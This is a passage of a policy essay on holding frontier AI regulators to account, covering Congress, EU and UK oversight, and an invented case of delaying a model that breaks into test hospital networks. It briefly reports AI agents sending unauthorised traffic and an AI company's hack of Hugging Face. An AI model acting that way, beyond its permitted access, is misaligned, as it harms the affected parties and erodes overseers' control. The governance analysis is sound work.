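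Legislators sometimes meet in private to discuss subjects that need much less secrecy than a working cyberattack does. In 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, organised nine closed forums for general discussion of AI policy with technology executives and others. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, object that the Senate released no comprehensive record of the forums, and blame the secrecy for the failure of several AI bills. The second claim is harder to establish, since many bills fail after public hearings.

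### What the new Congress has promised to investigate

Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler studied more than a century of congressional investigations for a 2016 book and found that the House investigates presidents more when their opponents control it, but they did not find this pattern in the Senate. Democrats will take over both houses on 3 January 2027, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

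According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats and outside groups have signalled that oversight will cover AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, the administration's decisions on chip exports, and federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance. Nvidia has received the most attention.

Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and his department. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes him in its tracker of such promises. Of the six entries dated from 24 November to 1 December, four are about Nvidia and none is about CAISSI.

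So far this looks like fire-alarm oversight, because a scandal has attracted attention that CAISI's routine work has not. The Nvidia investigation could still lead to questions about AI testing, since Lutnick's department runs the centre and imposed the June restrictions on Anthropic's models. A committee with subpoena power could demand the order that stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, if it exists in writing.

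Some Republicans are also investigating. In September Senator Josh Hawley told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that his Senate subcommittee was looking into the company's hack of Hugging Face, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

The administration seems ready to resist congressional investigations. In November the White House counsel warned Robert Garcia, the likely chair of the House Oversight Committee, that his investigations could amount to "blatant criminality", The Rio Times reported. Trump can also veto AI bills, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Investigations don't need a president's signature, so they may achieve more than legislation in the next two years.

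### Should Congress have a committee for AI?

Several committees in each house of Congress now deal with parts of AI policy. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, wants a Senate select committee to bring the discussion together. Chris Van Hollen proposed a joint committee of both houses that would leave legislation to the existing committees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). Van Hollen lost the Senate Democratic leadership contest to Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer has not said whether he supports the proposal. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, was already pushing for a House select committee in February 2025, Axios (2025) reported.

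Much of the opposition comes from people who would lose influence. Some incoming House chairs have lobbied against a select committee to protect their jurisdictions. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. As of 4 December, lawmakers had not decided whether to create a new Senate committee.

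Splitting oversight among many committees has drawbacks. In 2004 the commission on the September 11 attacks found that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees. Under a similar arrangement, a small AI testing centre could spend much of its time preparing for hearings, while no single committee learned enough about it to ask hard questions.

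A specialised committee can become too friendly with the agency it oversees. From 1946 Congress gave a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy control over nearly all nuclear legislation, along with access to secret information. Its members became experts, and also some of nuclear power's strongest supporters. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, after critics complained that it had neglected safety.

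AI companies would have an interest in who sat on a similar committee. House Democrats created their own AI commission in December 2025, and the announcement named five leading members (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025). A review of campaign records published by Truthout found that these members had received unusually large support from AI-linked donors and campaign groups. Van Hollen's version would be less risky than the atomic energy committee, because other committees could still write laws and hold their own hearings.

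In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) suggests a temporary commission of legislators, former officials, company representatives and independent experts that would report within six months. She cites the September 11 commission as a model. That commission led to a major reorganisation of the intelligence agencies, but Congress mostly ignored its advice to simplify congressional oversight. A temporary commission could help design a regulator, but another body would have to oversee that regulator afterwards.

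### Scrutiny in Brussels and London

The European Parliament oversees a much stronger regulator than Congress does, but its strongest sanction is so drastic that members are unlikely to use it over an ordinary failure, such as a badly run model test by the AI Office. Parliament can remove the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but it cannot dismiss a single commissioner or the head of the AI Office. Parliament has never passed such a vote, although Jacques Santer's Commission resigned in 1999 when it expected to lose one.

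For routine oversight, members of the European Parliament can question commissioners at hearings and send written questions, which the Commission is supposed to answer within six weeks, or three for priority questions. Parliament also votes each year on whether the Commission has managed the EU budget properly. Two of its committees run a joint working group that follows how the Commission enforces the AI Act. Members will probably learn little about the OpenAI and Anthropic cases while they are open, because the Commission keeps most of its investigation files confidential.

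The European Court of Auditors could provide an outside check on the AI Office before the Commission evaluates it in 2028. The Court chooses its own audits and can demand the Commission's documents. A typical audit takes about a year, so an audit of the AI Office would need to start by 2027.

In the UK, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee follows the work of the department that contains the AI Security Institute. In May 2024 the committee said it was concerned by reports that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, and asked the next government to name any company that had refused access. It was useful for a legislature to request this because the institute has its own reasons to keep quiet about refusals.

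The government normally replies to a committee's report within two months, but it need not follow the recommendations. Ministers can also decide which civil servants give evidence. Other witnesses can defy a committee with little consequence. Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum, refused to appear before another Commons committee in 2018. MPs formally admonished him in April 2019, and by the end of July he was a senior adviser to the prime minister.

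British committees depend less on the governing party than American ones do, since MPs from all parties elect most of the chairs and some chairs go to the opposition. An opposition MP always chairs the Public Accounts Committee, which questions officials about the National Audit Office's findings. The auditors could examine whether the institute spends its money well, though they do not question the merits of government policy.

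Neither committee is well suited to reviewing the institute's most sensitive tests. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sees secret material, but it mainly oversees the intelligence agencies, and the prime minister can stop parts of its reports from being published. The government could ask it to also review the institute's classified work, with technical staff to help it judge the tests.

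## How the three channels conflict

An invented case shows why a regulator cannot always satisfy judges, auditors and politicians at the same time.

### A 30-day delay

Suppose Congress lets a US regulator delay a model's release by up to 30 days if tests show a serious danger. The regulator tests a new model on copies of 20 hospital networks, and the model breaks into 14. It gets in through software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so the results are classified. The regulator orders a 30-day delay to give the software's makers time to fix the flaws.

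The developer sues over the delay. On day 12, a judge finds the two-page public record inadequate because it doesn't describe the tests behind the claim of a serious hacking risk. The judge leaves the delay in place but gives the regulator a week to explain its decision better. Meanwhile, the president wants the model released at once because a Chinese company is about to launch a similar one. The regulator is doing well by its own performance measure. It found 27 of the last 30 dangers that outsiders planted to test it, above its target of 25.

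American courts have made demands like this judge's. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that Ralls had been entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it, but not to see the classified evidence. The regulator might therefore satisfy the judge by disclosing how many networks the model broke into, without identifying the flaws.

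Each forum's request is understandable, but meeting it could cause trouble with another.

| Forum | What it asks for | What the regulator could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Reasons that the developer can answer | Disclose more about the tests | Attackers learn something useful, and testers fall behind on other models |
| Auditor | At least 25 of 30 planted dangers found | Keep its testers away from the lawsuit | The record stays thin and the judge lifts the delay |
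| President | The model on sale now | Lift the delay | The model reaches attackers before anyone fixes the flaws, and the file contains no good reason for the change |

The regulator's good score does little to settle the argument, because it does not show how often the regulator raises false alarms. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and the regulator flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, it would flag nine dangerous ones and nine safe ones. Going by these figures alone, a developer who objected to a delay would be right half the time.

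### Legality against speed

A regulator may need to act before the legal procedure has finished. If it gave ten days' notice before delaying a model's release, the developer could release the model on the second day. If the developer also published the model's weights, nobody could take them back. But a regulator that acts first and explains later may leave the kind of thin record the judge criticised.

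The same people often have to run the tests and explain them. Suppose six testers understand the hospital results well enough to write an unclassified account. Together they have 120 working days in four weeks. If the account takes 30 of those days, they lose a quarter of their testing time.

*Rethinking Democratic Accountability* (Behn, 2001) described a similar problem throughout American government. Overseers have detailed rules about finances and fairness, and they can more easily show that an agency broke a rule than that it did its job badly. An agency that follows every rule may therefore perform worse, which Behn called the "accountability dilemma". Kobrak's (2002) review summarised the book's complaint that auditors, lawyers and journalists punish broken rules and feel no duty to consider whether they were broken to improve performance.

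Behn's argument is plausible, but it does not show how often rules harm performance. *Do Managers Face a Performance Trade-off?* (2017) looked for such a trade-off in ten years of data on Danish public schools and found none. Principals who raised their pupils' results generally also did well on equity, accountability and procedural justice. This is good evidence that the dilemma is not universal. However, some principals may be better at everything, and comparing them with weaker ones does not show what either would lose by spending a week on paperwork. Schools also seldom face a decision as urgent as the one about the hospital networks.

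A regulator can reduce the conflict by writing down its reasons as it works. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes that AI developers and governments record important decisions before acting on them, and that they never keep a record's existence secret, even when its contents are. A regulator that did this could have a short unclassified account ready on the first day.

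They also describe an episode that shows how hard it is to choose the right length for a delay. OpenAI's engineers noticed in May that agents were sending unauthorised traffic, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A regulator with 30 days to review the model might have cleared it between May and July, especially if its staff rushed the end of the review, as the FDA's staff may have done near their deadlines.

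### Legality against political direction

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could almost certainly dismiss the regulator's director, but the next director would still have to obey the statute. If the statute requires the regulator to delay any model that breaks into most of the test networks, the director cannot lawfully allow an early release, even if the president wants one. If the statute only permits a delay, the director has more freedom to consider other things, perhaps including competition with China.

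Courts accept that elections change policy. In *State Farm*, the case about automatic seat belts, four justices wrote that a new administration could reasonably reconsider the costs and benefits of its predecessor's rules. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), a case about swearing on television, the Supreme Court held that an agency does not have to prove that its new policy is better than the old one. But the agency must give a fuller explanation if the new policy depends on facts that contradict its earlier findings. A new director could therefore argue that the danger to hospitals was worth accepting, but would have trouble using the same test results to claim that there was no danger.

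The director would also have to avoid giving a false reason. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the department's stated reason, enforcing voting rights, seemed contrived. The Court accepted that officials may have political motives in addition to their stated reasons. But a director who released the model to please the president and cited new safety tests as the reason could lose in court if the tests played no real part in the decision.

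In practice, courts limit a president's power to block a model more than the power to release one, because the hospitals would probably lack standing to challenge an early release.

A government may also learn to make political decisions look lawful. Peterson built a mathematical model of a government that inherits standard review procedures from its predecessor. The procedures make openly illegal acts easier to catch, but officials can also revise a doubtful decision until it passes. For illustration, if each version had a 5% chance of passing and surviving later challenges, 20 independent attempts would give a 64% chance that at least one did. In Peterson's model, limiting the number of attempts and letting people challenge decisions faster both reduce the danger. Peterson is mainly concerned with governments that use AI in their own administration, and the model does not show how often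 officials behave this way. But a regulator's lawyers could similarly revise the written reasons for releasing a favoured AI model until they pass review.

### Measured results against political priorities

A regulator that gets better at finding dangers will probably delay more models, which will annoy a president who wants them released. The president could tell it to aim instead to finish 90% of its reviews within 15 days. Elected leaders have a good claim to choose such targets, since voters may reasonably accept some risk in return for useful products. But staff who must deliver what a politician has promised may stop passing on bad news.

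NASA's space shuttle is the best-known example. NASA had promised frequent flights and planned 24 a year by 1990, but flew only nine in 1985. The night before *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA managers objected, Thiokol's managers withdrew the warning, and the officials who made the final decision never heard about it. A seal failed, and all seven crew members died.

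Romzek and Dubnick (1987), in *Accountability in the Public Sector*, argued that the way NASA was held accountable was partly to blame for the Challenger accident. They distinguished four types of accountability: legal, political, bureaucratic and professional. Under bureaucratic accountability, staff answer to their superiors. Under professional accountability, managers rely on experts, who answer to the standards of their profession. In their view, NASA had relied heavily on professional accountability in the 1960s, but later efforts to satisfy politicians and manage staff through the hierarchy distracted it from professional standards. They warned that reforms after the accident could make this worse.

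The events of that night fit the argument well, since managers overrode the engineers and the warning did not get through the hierarchy to the top. But NASA relied on experts in the 1960s, and a fire still killed three astronauts on the launch pad in 1967. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued instead that engineers and managers had both got used to damaged seals, because earlier flights had come home safely. If so, the experts' own standards had slipped. The official inquiry found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed it to launch that day, so any political influence probably came through the schedule and the budget.

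After a second shuttle, *Columbia*, broke up in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) said that the White House and Congress must recognise the role of their decisions in the accident. It also found that foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank as on *Columbia*'s last flight in 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence, and that NASA had failed to notice the trend. The first finding supports Romzek and Dubnick's argument, and the second is closer to Vaughan's. Two accidents at one agency cannot show how often other agencies under similar pressure avoid disaster.

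An AI regulator's testers could end up in the same position as Thiokol's engineers. Judges mostly hear from the regulator's lawyers, and presidents deal with its director. A tester who doubted that a model was safe might have no way of telling a judge or the president.

### Trying to satisfy everyone

An organisation can also get into trouble by trying to please all its overseers. Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, called this "multiple accountabilities disorder". He argued that people mean five different things by accountability. They may want an organisation to be open (transparency), to face consequences (liability), to do what its masters want (controllability), to follow the rules (responsibility) or to meet the public's needs and demands (responsiveness). These expectations can conflict, which makes the organisation less effective.

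Koppell's example was ICANN, a private non-profit that has managed the internet's domain names since 1998. It worked under an agreement with the US Commerce Department, but internet users around the world wanted a say too. In 2000 ICANN let users elect five of its directors, then abandoned the elections two years later. Koppell thought conflicting expectations made ICANN's early years harder for its leaders.

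The case shows that ICANN's critics wanted different things, but it is weaker evidence that these differences did lasting damage. Thomas Lenard and Larry White worried that ICANN would lose its outside oversight, yet in an article quoted in Crocker's *ICANN Chair Responds to TPI’s ICANN Accountability Concerns*, they wrote that it had made no major missteps in 16 years. Others thought ICANN had too little accountability. Mueller (2009), in *ICANN Inc Accountability and Participation in the Governance of Critical Internet Resources*, explained that corporations normally answer to members or shareholders, to customers who can go elsewhere, and to courts or regulators. ICANN had mostly responded to criticism by giving the public more chances to comment. Commenters who cannot impose consequences are a weak forum in Bovens's terms.

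An agency can answer to many forums without facing conflict between them. *Conflictual Accountability* (Schillemans, Overman and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey completed by the heads of 496 agencies in Australia and six European countries. Nearly all felt accountable to many forums, but only about half said those forums held mostly different views about their agency's main task. Regulators and large agencies reported conflict more often, so a frontier AI regulator should probably expect it.

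When forums disagreed, ministries also tended to send more senior people to meetings with the agency. Ministers may step in because of the conflict, or politically important agencies may attract both conflict and ministers; the survey does not show which. Either way, the dispute over the 30-day delay would probably attract political attention just when the regulator's staff most needed to concentrate on the evidence.

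Conflict can also make decisions better. *Incorporating Public Values Through Multiple Accountability* (2021) studied how a Dutch health agency set quality standards for emergency care. Answering to several forums made the process less efficient, but it could help the agency deal with conflicting values. A developer's lawsuit might likewise reveal something that an AI regulator's own testers had missed.

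### How being held to account changes judgement

Psychologists have tested whether people think better when they expect to explain themselves. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed this research and found that accountability can reduce a bias, have no effect on it or make it worse. It helps most when people learn, before making a decision, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know, and which is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. People who know the audience's view tend to move towards it, while those who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments in their own defence.

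A judge meets most of these conditions, although few judges are well informed about AI. The president in the invented case, by contrast, has already announced the desired answer, which invites staff to agree. The testers might have checked their methods more carefully if they had expected from the start to defend them in court, but if they first thought about it on day 12, they would be more likely to defend whatever they had done.

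It also matters whether overseers judge how people decided or how the decision turned out. In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw tried several ways of discouraging people from putting more money into a product that had done badly. One that worked was telling them they would be judged on how they made the decision. By analogy, a regulator judged only on results might extend a mistaken delay in the hope of proving itself right.

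The chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that emphasise the benefits of judging the process, but it also points out blind spots in them. In 2011, Bart de Langhe and colleagues found that judging the process improved people's estimates when each clue contributed separately to the answer, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on another. Testing an AI model may be more like the second, harder task, since a modest hacking ability can become dangerous if the model can also work unsupervised for days.

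Judging people by their results can work better over time if they get regular feedback. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with over a thousand participants, forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew, but the second group shared more useful knowledge with others. An AI regulator could use both methods for forecasts whose outcomes are soon known, but its overseers would have to judge the 30-day delay mainly by how the regulator reached its decision.

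### From individuals to agencies

Most of these experiments tested individuals on artificial tasks. In *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) found that accountability had many desirable effects but warned that these do not always carry over to government. They count 266 experiments in their supplement. About 83% of the research took place in laboratories, and 73% used mostly students, who respond more strongly to accountability than professionals do.

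Schillemans (2022), in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, therefore tested people who make such judgements for a living. In one experiment, 85 judges and other legal professionals read 18 pieces of evidence, split evenly between the two sides, about whether a chief executive had mismanaged a bankrupt organisation. Those who expected to explain their judgement in person to colleagues and professors remembered more of the evidence correctly and made fewer mistakes, but they were no better at weighing both sides in their written reasons. In two earlier experiments, participants received only a written notice that someone would assess their judgement. The notice had no effect, apparently because some participants missed or disregarded it.

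Professionals can also become less objective when they expect to answer to someone. Brown's *Do the Right Thing* (1999) put advertising agency staff through a simulated meeting and found that accountability sometimes led them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to, even if it was not the most accurate. A tester who reports to a director under pressure from the president might do the same.

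Two experiments are closer to the conflict in the invented case. In *Dissecting multiple accountabilities*, Aleksovska and Schillemans (2022) gave 270 Dutch regulators a realistic scenario. Conflicting demands affected whether the regulators sought help or put off the work more than the number of forums did. Seeking help could improve a review, but delaying it would be risky under a 30-day limit, because the developer could release the model when time ran out.

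In *Management of Multiple Accountabilities Through Setting Priorities* (Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2022), British and Dutch civil servants were asked to choose which forum's demands to meet first. The threat of a sanction consistently mattered most. This suggests that a regulator's director would pay more attention to a president who can dismiss them than to an auditor who can only publish a critical report, even if the auditor understands the tests better.

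The experiment with judges is compatible with Koop and Hanretty's finding, in *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, that formal accountability to politicians did not improve competition authorities' work. The study measured formal requirements such as annual reports, which may hardly affect how an official handles a particular case, whereas the judges knew that they would soon have to explain one judgement face to face. An AI regulator could create the same expectation by having its testers defend each major finding to outside specialists with security clearance before the director decides.

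## Which channel should prevail

When a judge, a president and an auditor want different things from a regulator, one view has to prevail. In the invented case of the 30-day delay, the model either goes on sale early or it doesn't. Scholars have suggested at least five ways to settle such conflicts. Courts or elected leaders could have the last word, or good results could count for more than the views of either. A country could also let the channels compete without a fixed ranking, or rank them differently for different kinds of decision.

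### What accountability is for

People tend to rank the channels by what they think accountability should achieve. Bovens distinguished three purposes. From the democratic perspective, accountability lets voters and their representatives control officials. From the constitutional perspective, it stops officials from abusing their power. From the learning perspective, it gives officials feedback that improves their work. *Does Public Accountability Work?* (Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart, 2008) turned these purposes into tests and applied them to the boards that oversee Dutch agencies. The last column below applies the tests to AI.

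| Perspective | Test | What an AI regulator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Can elected representatives find out what the agency does and change it? | Leaders whom politicians can question and replace |
| Constitutional | Can outsiders uncover an abuse of power and stop it? | Courts and auditors whom the government cannot dismiss |
| Learning | Does the agency get feedback that helps it improve? | Planted dangers, reports of near misses and repeat tests |

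An arrangement can pass one test and fail another. Judges who strike down a regulation may be preventing an abuse, but they are also overruling people who answer to voters. Strict checks against corruption can make an agency so preoccupied with procedure that it stops learning. So two people can agree on all the facts about an AI regulator and still rank the channels differently. Someone who mainly fears that a president will use the regulator to punish a company will want judges to prevail, while someone more worried that the regulator will miss a dangerous model will care more about how well it tests. Most people want democratic control, protection against abuse and an agency that learns, and Bovens accepted that any overall assessment depends on a view of what good democratic government looks like.

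### Legality first

On the first view, neither a good result nor an order from above can excuse an unlawful act. If Congress lets the regulator delay a model's release for 30 days, the regulator must allow the release on the 31st day, however dangerous the model is and whatever the president wants. People who hold this view need not think that judges understand AI. They treat the law as a limit that rules out some decisions and leaves the choice among the rest to somebody else. Caputo (2025) points out in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that courts can check whether an agency gave its true reasons and considered the whole record, even when they cannot tell whether it reached the right answer.

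Critics reply that courts do much more than set limits. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, argue that American thinking about accountability centres on courts and is "no longer fit for purpose". Traditional legal reasoning applies settled general rules to particular cases, whereas technical experts often have to work with probabilities and margins of error. Each extra step that a company can challenge in court also favours companies that can afford repeated lawsuits. An agency also loses legitimacy when it spends years preparing for lawsuits while people are being harmed.

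Winning in court can help a regulator answer criticism from its other overseers. In the 1990s British Telecom sued the telecoms regulator, Oftel, over new controls on anti-competitive conduct, and lost. When a parliamentary committee suggested that these controls made Oftel's head prosecutor, judge and jury, he answered that the judges had already rejected that complaint. But the judges had decided only that the controls were lawful, so Parliament could still reasonably ask whether they were wise.

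These are good arguments for simpler procedures and for judges who stay within their role, but they do not show that a regulator should ever break the law. A legislature that finds 30 days too short can allow 60. If one director could ignore the limit to stop a dangerous model, the next could ignore it to hurt a company the president dislikes. The main weakness of this answer is that it settles little, because most of what an AI regulator might do wrong, such as running a poor test or clearing a model too readily, would be lawful.

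### Elected control first

Two political scientists had the classic argument about elected control in 1940 and 1941. Carl Friedrich, at Harvard, thought modern government had become too technical for a parliament to direct or check in detail. He expected a responsible official to respond to both technical knowledge and public feeling. Other experts could judge the official's use of technical knowledge, because they would notice if the official ignored what their profession knew. Friedrich also wanted officials to show initiative, and thought they should answer for failing to act as much as for acting wrongly.

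Herman Finer, a British political scientist, disagreed. Friedrich had opened with the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Germany annex part of Czechoslovakia. In *Administrative Responsibility in Democratic Government*, Finer presumed that Friedrich meant this example to show that answering to Parliament did not work. Finer thought elected representatives should direct officials in as much detail as was technically feasible. He valued officials' sense of duty but thought it could not replace this control, because an official can sincerely want to serve the public and still be wrong about what it needs. He also expected responsibility to make government more efficient in the long run. Jackson (2009), in *Responsibility versus accountability in the Friedrich‐Finer debate*, frames the dispute as one between responsibility and accountability. In those terms, Friedrich relied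 on officials' own standards and Finer on outsiders who could correct them.

Neither answer applies easily to frontier AI. Friedrich's answer relies on a profession that can recognise bad work, but AI researchers have not agreed how to measure a model's safety, and many of them work for the companies concerned. Finer's relies on politicians who can give sensible, detailed instructions. Politicians can decide how much risk to accept from hacking tools, but few could say which tests would measure it.

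In the United States, the modern case for elected control is mostly about the president. *Presidential Administration* (Kagan 2001) defends the close control that Bill Clinton, for whom Kagan had worked, exercised over agencies. Kagan argued that presidential direction makes agencies more accountable as well as more effective, because a president answers to a national electorate and is far more visible than an agency head. When Congress gives a power to an agency head, she would normally assume that the president may direct its use, except at independent commissions. As a Supreme Court justice, she wrote a 2020 dissent defending Congress's right to protect the head of a consumer finance agency from dismissal. Her view therefore supports much less presidential control than *Trump v. Slaughter* does.

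Many legal scholars think even Kagan's version gives presidents too much power. Kovacs (2021), in *From Presidential Administration to Bureaucratic Dictatorship*, objects that Kagan's way of reading statutes let her avoid the constitutional problem of a president usurping power. According to *The Making of Presidential Administration*, for most of American history the White House needed specific legal authority to play any part in an agency's rules or cases. Recent Supreme Court decisions rest on a stronger theory, in which officials owe their legitimacy to a chain of command from the president. Shane (2023) rejects this theory as bad history and bad constitutional interpretation. Legal Planet's *Rethinking Presidential Administration* (2021) raises the practical objection that White House control can sideline both the agency's experts, who know far more about the subject, and the law that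 Congress passed.

Defenders of presidential control can answer the practical objection by making that control visible. *Controlling Presidential Control* suggests rules that force the White House to disclose its involvement, and judicial review that rewards agencies for disclosing it. In the invented case, the president would have to order the model's release in writing and state that competition with China justified the risk. Voters could then judge the choice. Kagan wanted courts to defer more when a president had openly taken responsibility, whereas *Presidential Maladministration* argues for closer review when the White House has interfered with an independent agency's rules. The two proposals are easier to reconcile if courts distinguish open direction from hidden pressure.

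Kagan also thought presidents should stay out of formal decisions about particular parties. Pierce (2026) notes that she gave these decisions only a few paragraphs. They deserve more attention in frontier AI regulation, where many of the major decisions will concern a single company's model.

### Results first

People who put results first think overseers should judge an agency mainly by whether it achieves the useful purpose it exists for. They would give an agency that performs well some freedom from rules about hiring, spending and procedure. Iowa made a deal like this with six state departments in 2003, giving them more control over staff and purchasing in return for savings and measurable results. Congress had planned trials of the same idea in its 1993 performance law, but the White House budget office never approved any.

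The financial crisis of 2008 shows why this view is appealing. Scott (2013), in *Evaluating the Performance and Accountability of Regulators*, makes much the same complaint as Behn, that overseers mostly check whether regulators followed the rules. An official inquiry in Ireland found that the financial regulator had paid more attention to processes than to outcomes and had never formed its own view of the banks' risks. Its staff knew that a bank could get intrusive demands set aside by complaining to the staff's superiors.

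But measuring outcomes would not have helped bank regulators either, because the outcomes looked excellent until the financial crisis. No federally insured American bank failed in 2005 or 2006, and more than 450 failed between 2008 and 2012. An overseer who relaxed the rules for regulators with the best results would have done so just before the crisis. Years without an incident would be equally poor evidence that an AI regulator was doing its job well.

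Supporters could reply that overseers should reward skill, measured by planted dangers and graded forecasts, rather than the absence of disasters. That would make a modest version of the deal reasonable. A regulator that found 27 of 30 planted dangers could have more freedom to hire testers quickly or buy computing time without a long tender. It should not have more freedom to skip hearings, because a company's right to respond protects it when the regulator is wrong, and good average results do not show when that is.

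Some people want to apply the same principle to private regulators. The law professor Gillian Hadfield proposes that governments set safety outcomes and license private organisations to achieve them, with AI developers paying for their oversight. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to such proposals and would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would lose money if they misjudged the risk. Insurers would have a stronger reason to be careful, but they would have no better data on catastrophes than anyone else, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt them before they had paid for the damage.

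### Overlapping channels without a ranking

In 2000, Colin Scott argued against choosing one channel to prevail. British regulators already answered to many bodies with different concerns, and he thought the tension between them was useful. In privately run prisons, for example, each site had a government controller who might grow too friendly with the prison's director, but inspectors, an ombudsman, auditors and courts were also watching, and one of them would probably notice. If one concern, such as saving money, began to crowd out another, such as humane treatment, the government could weaken the first or strengthen the second without declaring either supreme. In 2014, Scott wrote that the growth of private and international regulation had made traditional democratic accounts of accountability even harder to sustain.

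*Redundant Accountability* (2010) examined nine Dutch agencies that had to account for the same conduct to more than one body. This took effort, but it made bad behaviour more likely to be discovered and helped ministries learn things that the agencies already knew. Nine case studies of ordinary agencies cannot show whether these benefits usually outweigh the effort.

The benefits also depend on the overseers having separate sources of information. Suppose a court, an auditor and a committee each have a 60% chance of noticing a serious mistake when they see the evidence. If all three see it and judge it independently, they will all miss the mistake about 6% of the time. If they instead rely on the regulator's file, and there is a 30% chance that the evidence is missing from it, they will all miss the mistake about 34% of the time. Adding a fourth overseer who reads the same file would reduce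 this only to about 32%. Scott recognised that several overseers could all fail together if information was hidden from them. In frontier AI, giving one auditor direct access to the models would probably help more than adding another committee.

Too many overseers can also overload an agency. Bovens and colleagues describe this overload as heavy demands on an agency's time, contradictory criteria, unrealistic standards, or standards that encourage it to pursue the wrong goal. Scott himself has argued that regulators tend to have too little power and too much accountability. And without an agreed ranking, an agency may obey whichever overseer can hurt it most, as the experiments with British and Dutch civil servants suggest. In Washington that is now usually the president. Leaving the ranking open may therefore put elected control first without anyone having chosen that order.

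### Who would supervise the supervisors?

A proposal by Peter Wills, a researcher on AI governance, is a good test of these answers because it would give officials unusually wide discretion. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* argues that AI companies should face something like bank supervision. By law, a company could train a model above some threshold of computing power only if it submitted to supervisors, who could read internal documents, sit in on meetings and question staff. At first, supervisors might only spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

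Wills favors supervision because nobody knows enough yet to write good detailed rules. Rules written today might be obsolete in a year, and companies can plan around rules they can predict. Supervisors can ask about whatever worries them, and can leave companies alone if the feared risks do not appear. Wills admits that supervisors might act arbitrarily, become too friendly with the industry or block useful products. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* would therefore allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation could achieve the goal, where the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could work.

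Courts would have trouble holding such supervisors to account. Informal advice leaves no order to challenge, and a company that must deal with the same team next year has good reason not to sue. Courts can still act in extreme cases. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association proceed with a claim that the head of New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its gun advocacy.

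Politicians could replace the supervisors but would find it hard to know when to do so. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills's work, explains that supervisors win cooperation partly by promising confidentiality. The public may learn about their mistakes only after a disaster. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough.

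Wills relies mainly on overlap. His safeguards, as quoted in the essay, include moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised, and having other organisations review their work. He also suggests examining the same issue at several companies at once, dividing the job between overlapping agencies and appointing someone to argue the opposite case. This would be feasible for AI. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank groups, and the essay counts only three to six American companies at the frontier of AI.

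Most of these safeguards protect against leniency and would do less for a company whose supervisor was hostile or overcautious. Since 1994, American bank regulators have had to offer an internal appeal against supervisors' findings, but banks rarely use it, perhaps for the same reason they rarely sue. An AI company might be more willing to appeal if specialists from outside the agency heard the case and the agency then assigned it a different supervisor.

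When a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund enough money, banking law also requires an inspector general to investigate how the bank's supervisors performed, whether or not any politician asks. An AI law could usefully require the same after any serious incident at a supervised company. It could also make supervisors record each time a senior official overruled them after hearing from the company, which would have exposed the problem in Ireland. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a record makes people answerable but not accountable unless it can lead to a correction or a sanction. They would pay more attention to how many decisions changed after a challenge than to how often somebody stopped a model. Wills's proposal seems defensible with all this in place, but without it supervisors would hold great power and answer mainly to each other.

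### Should an order wait for a court?

Legality and speed conflict most when a regulator wants to suspend a model before a judge has looked at the evidence. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on.

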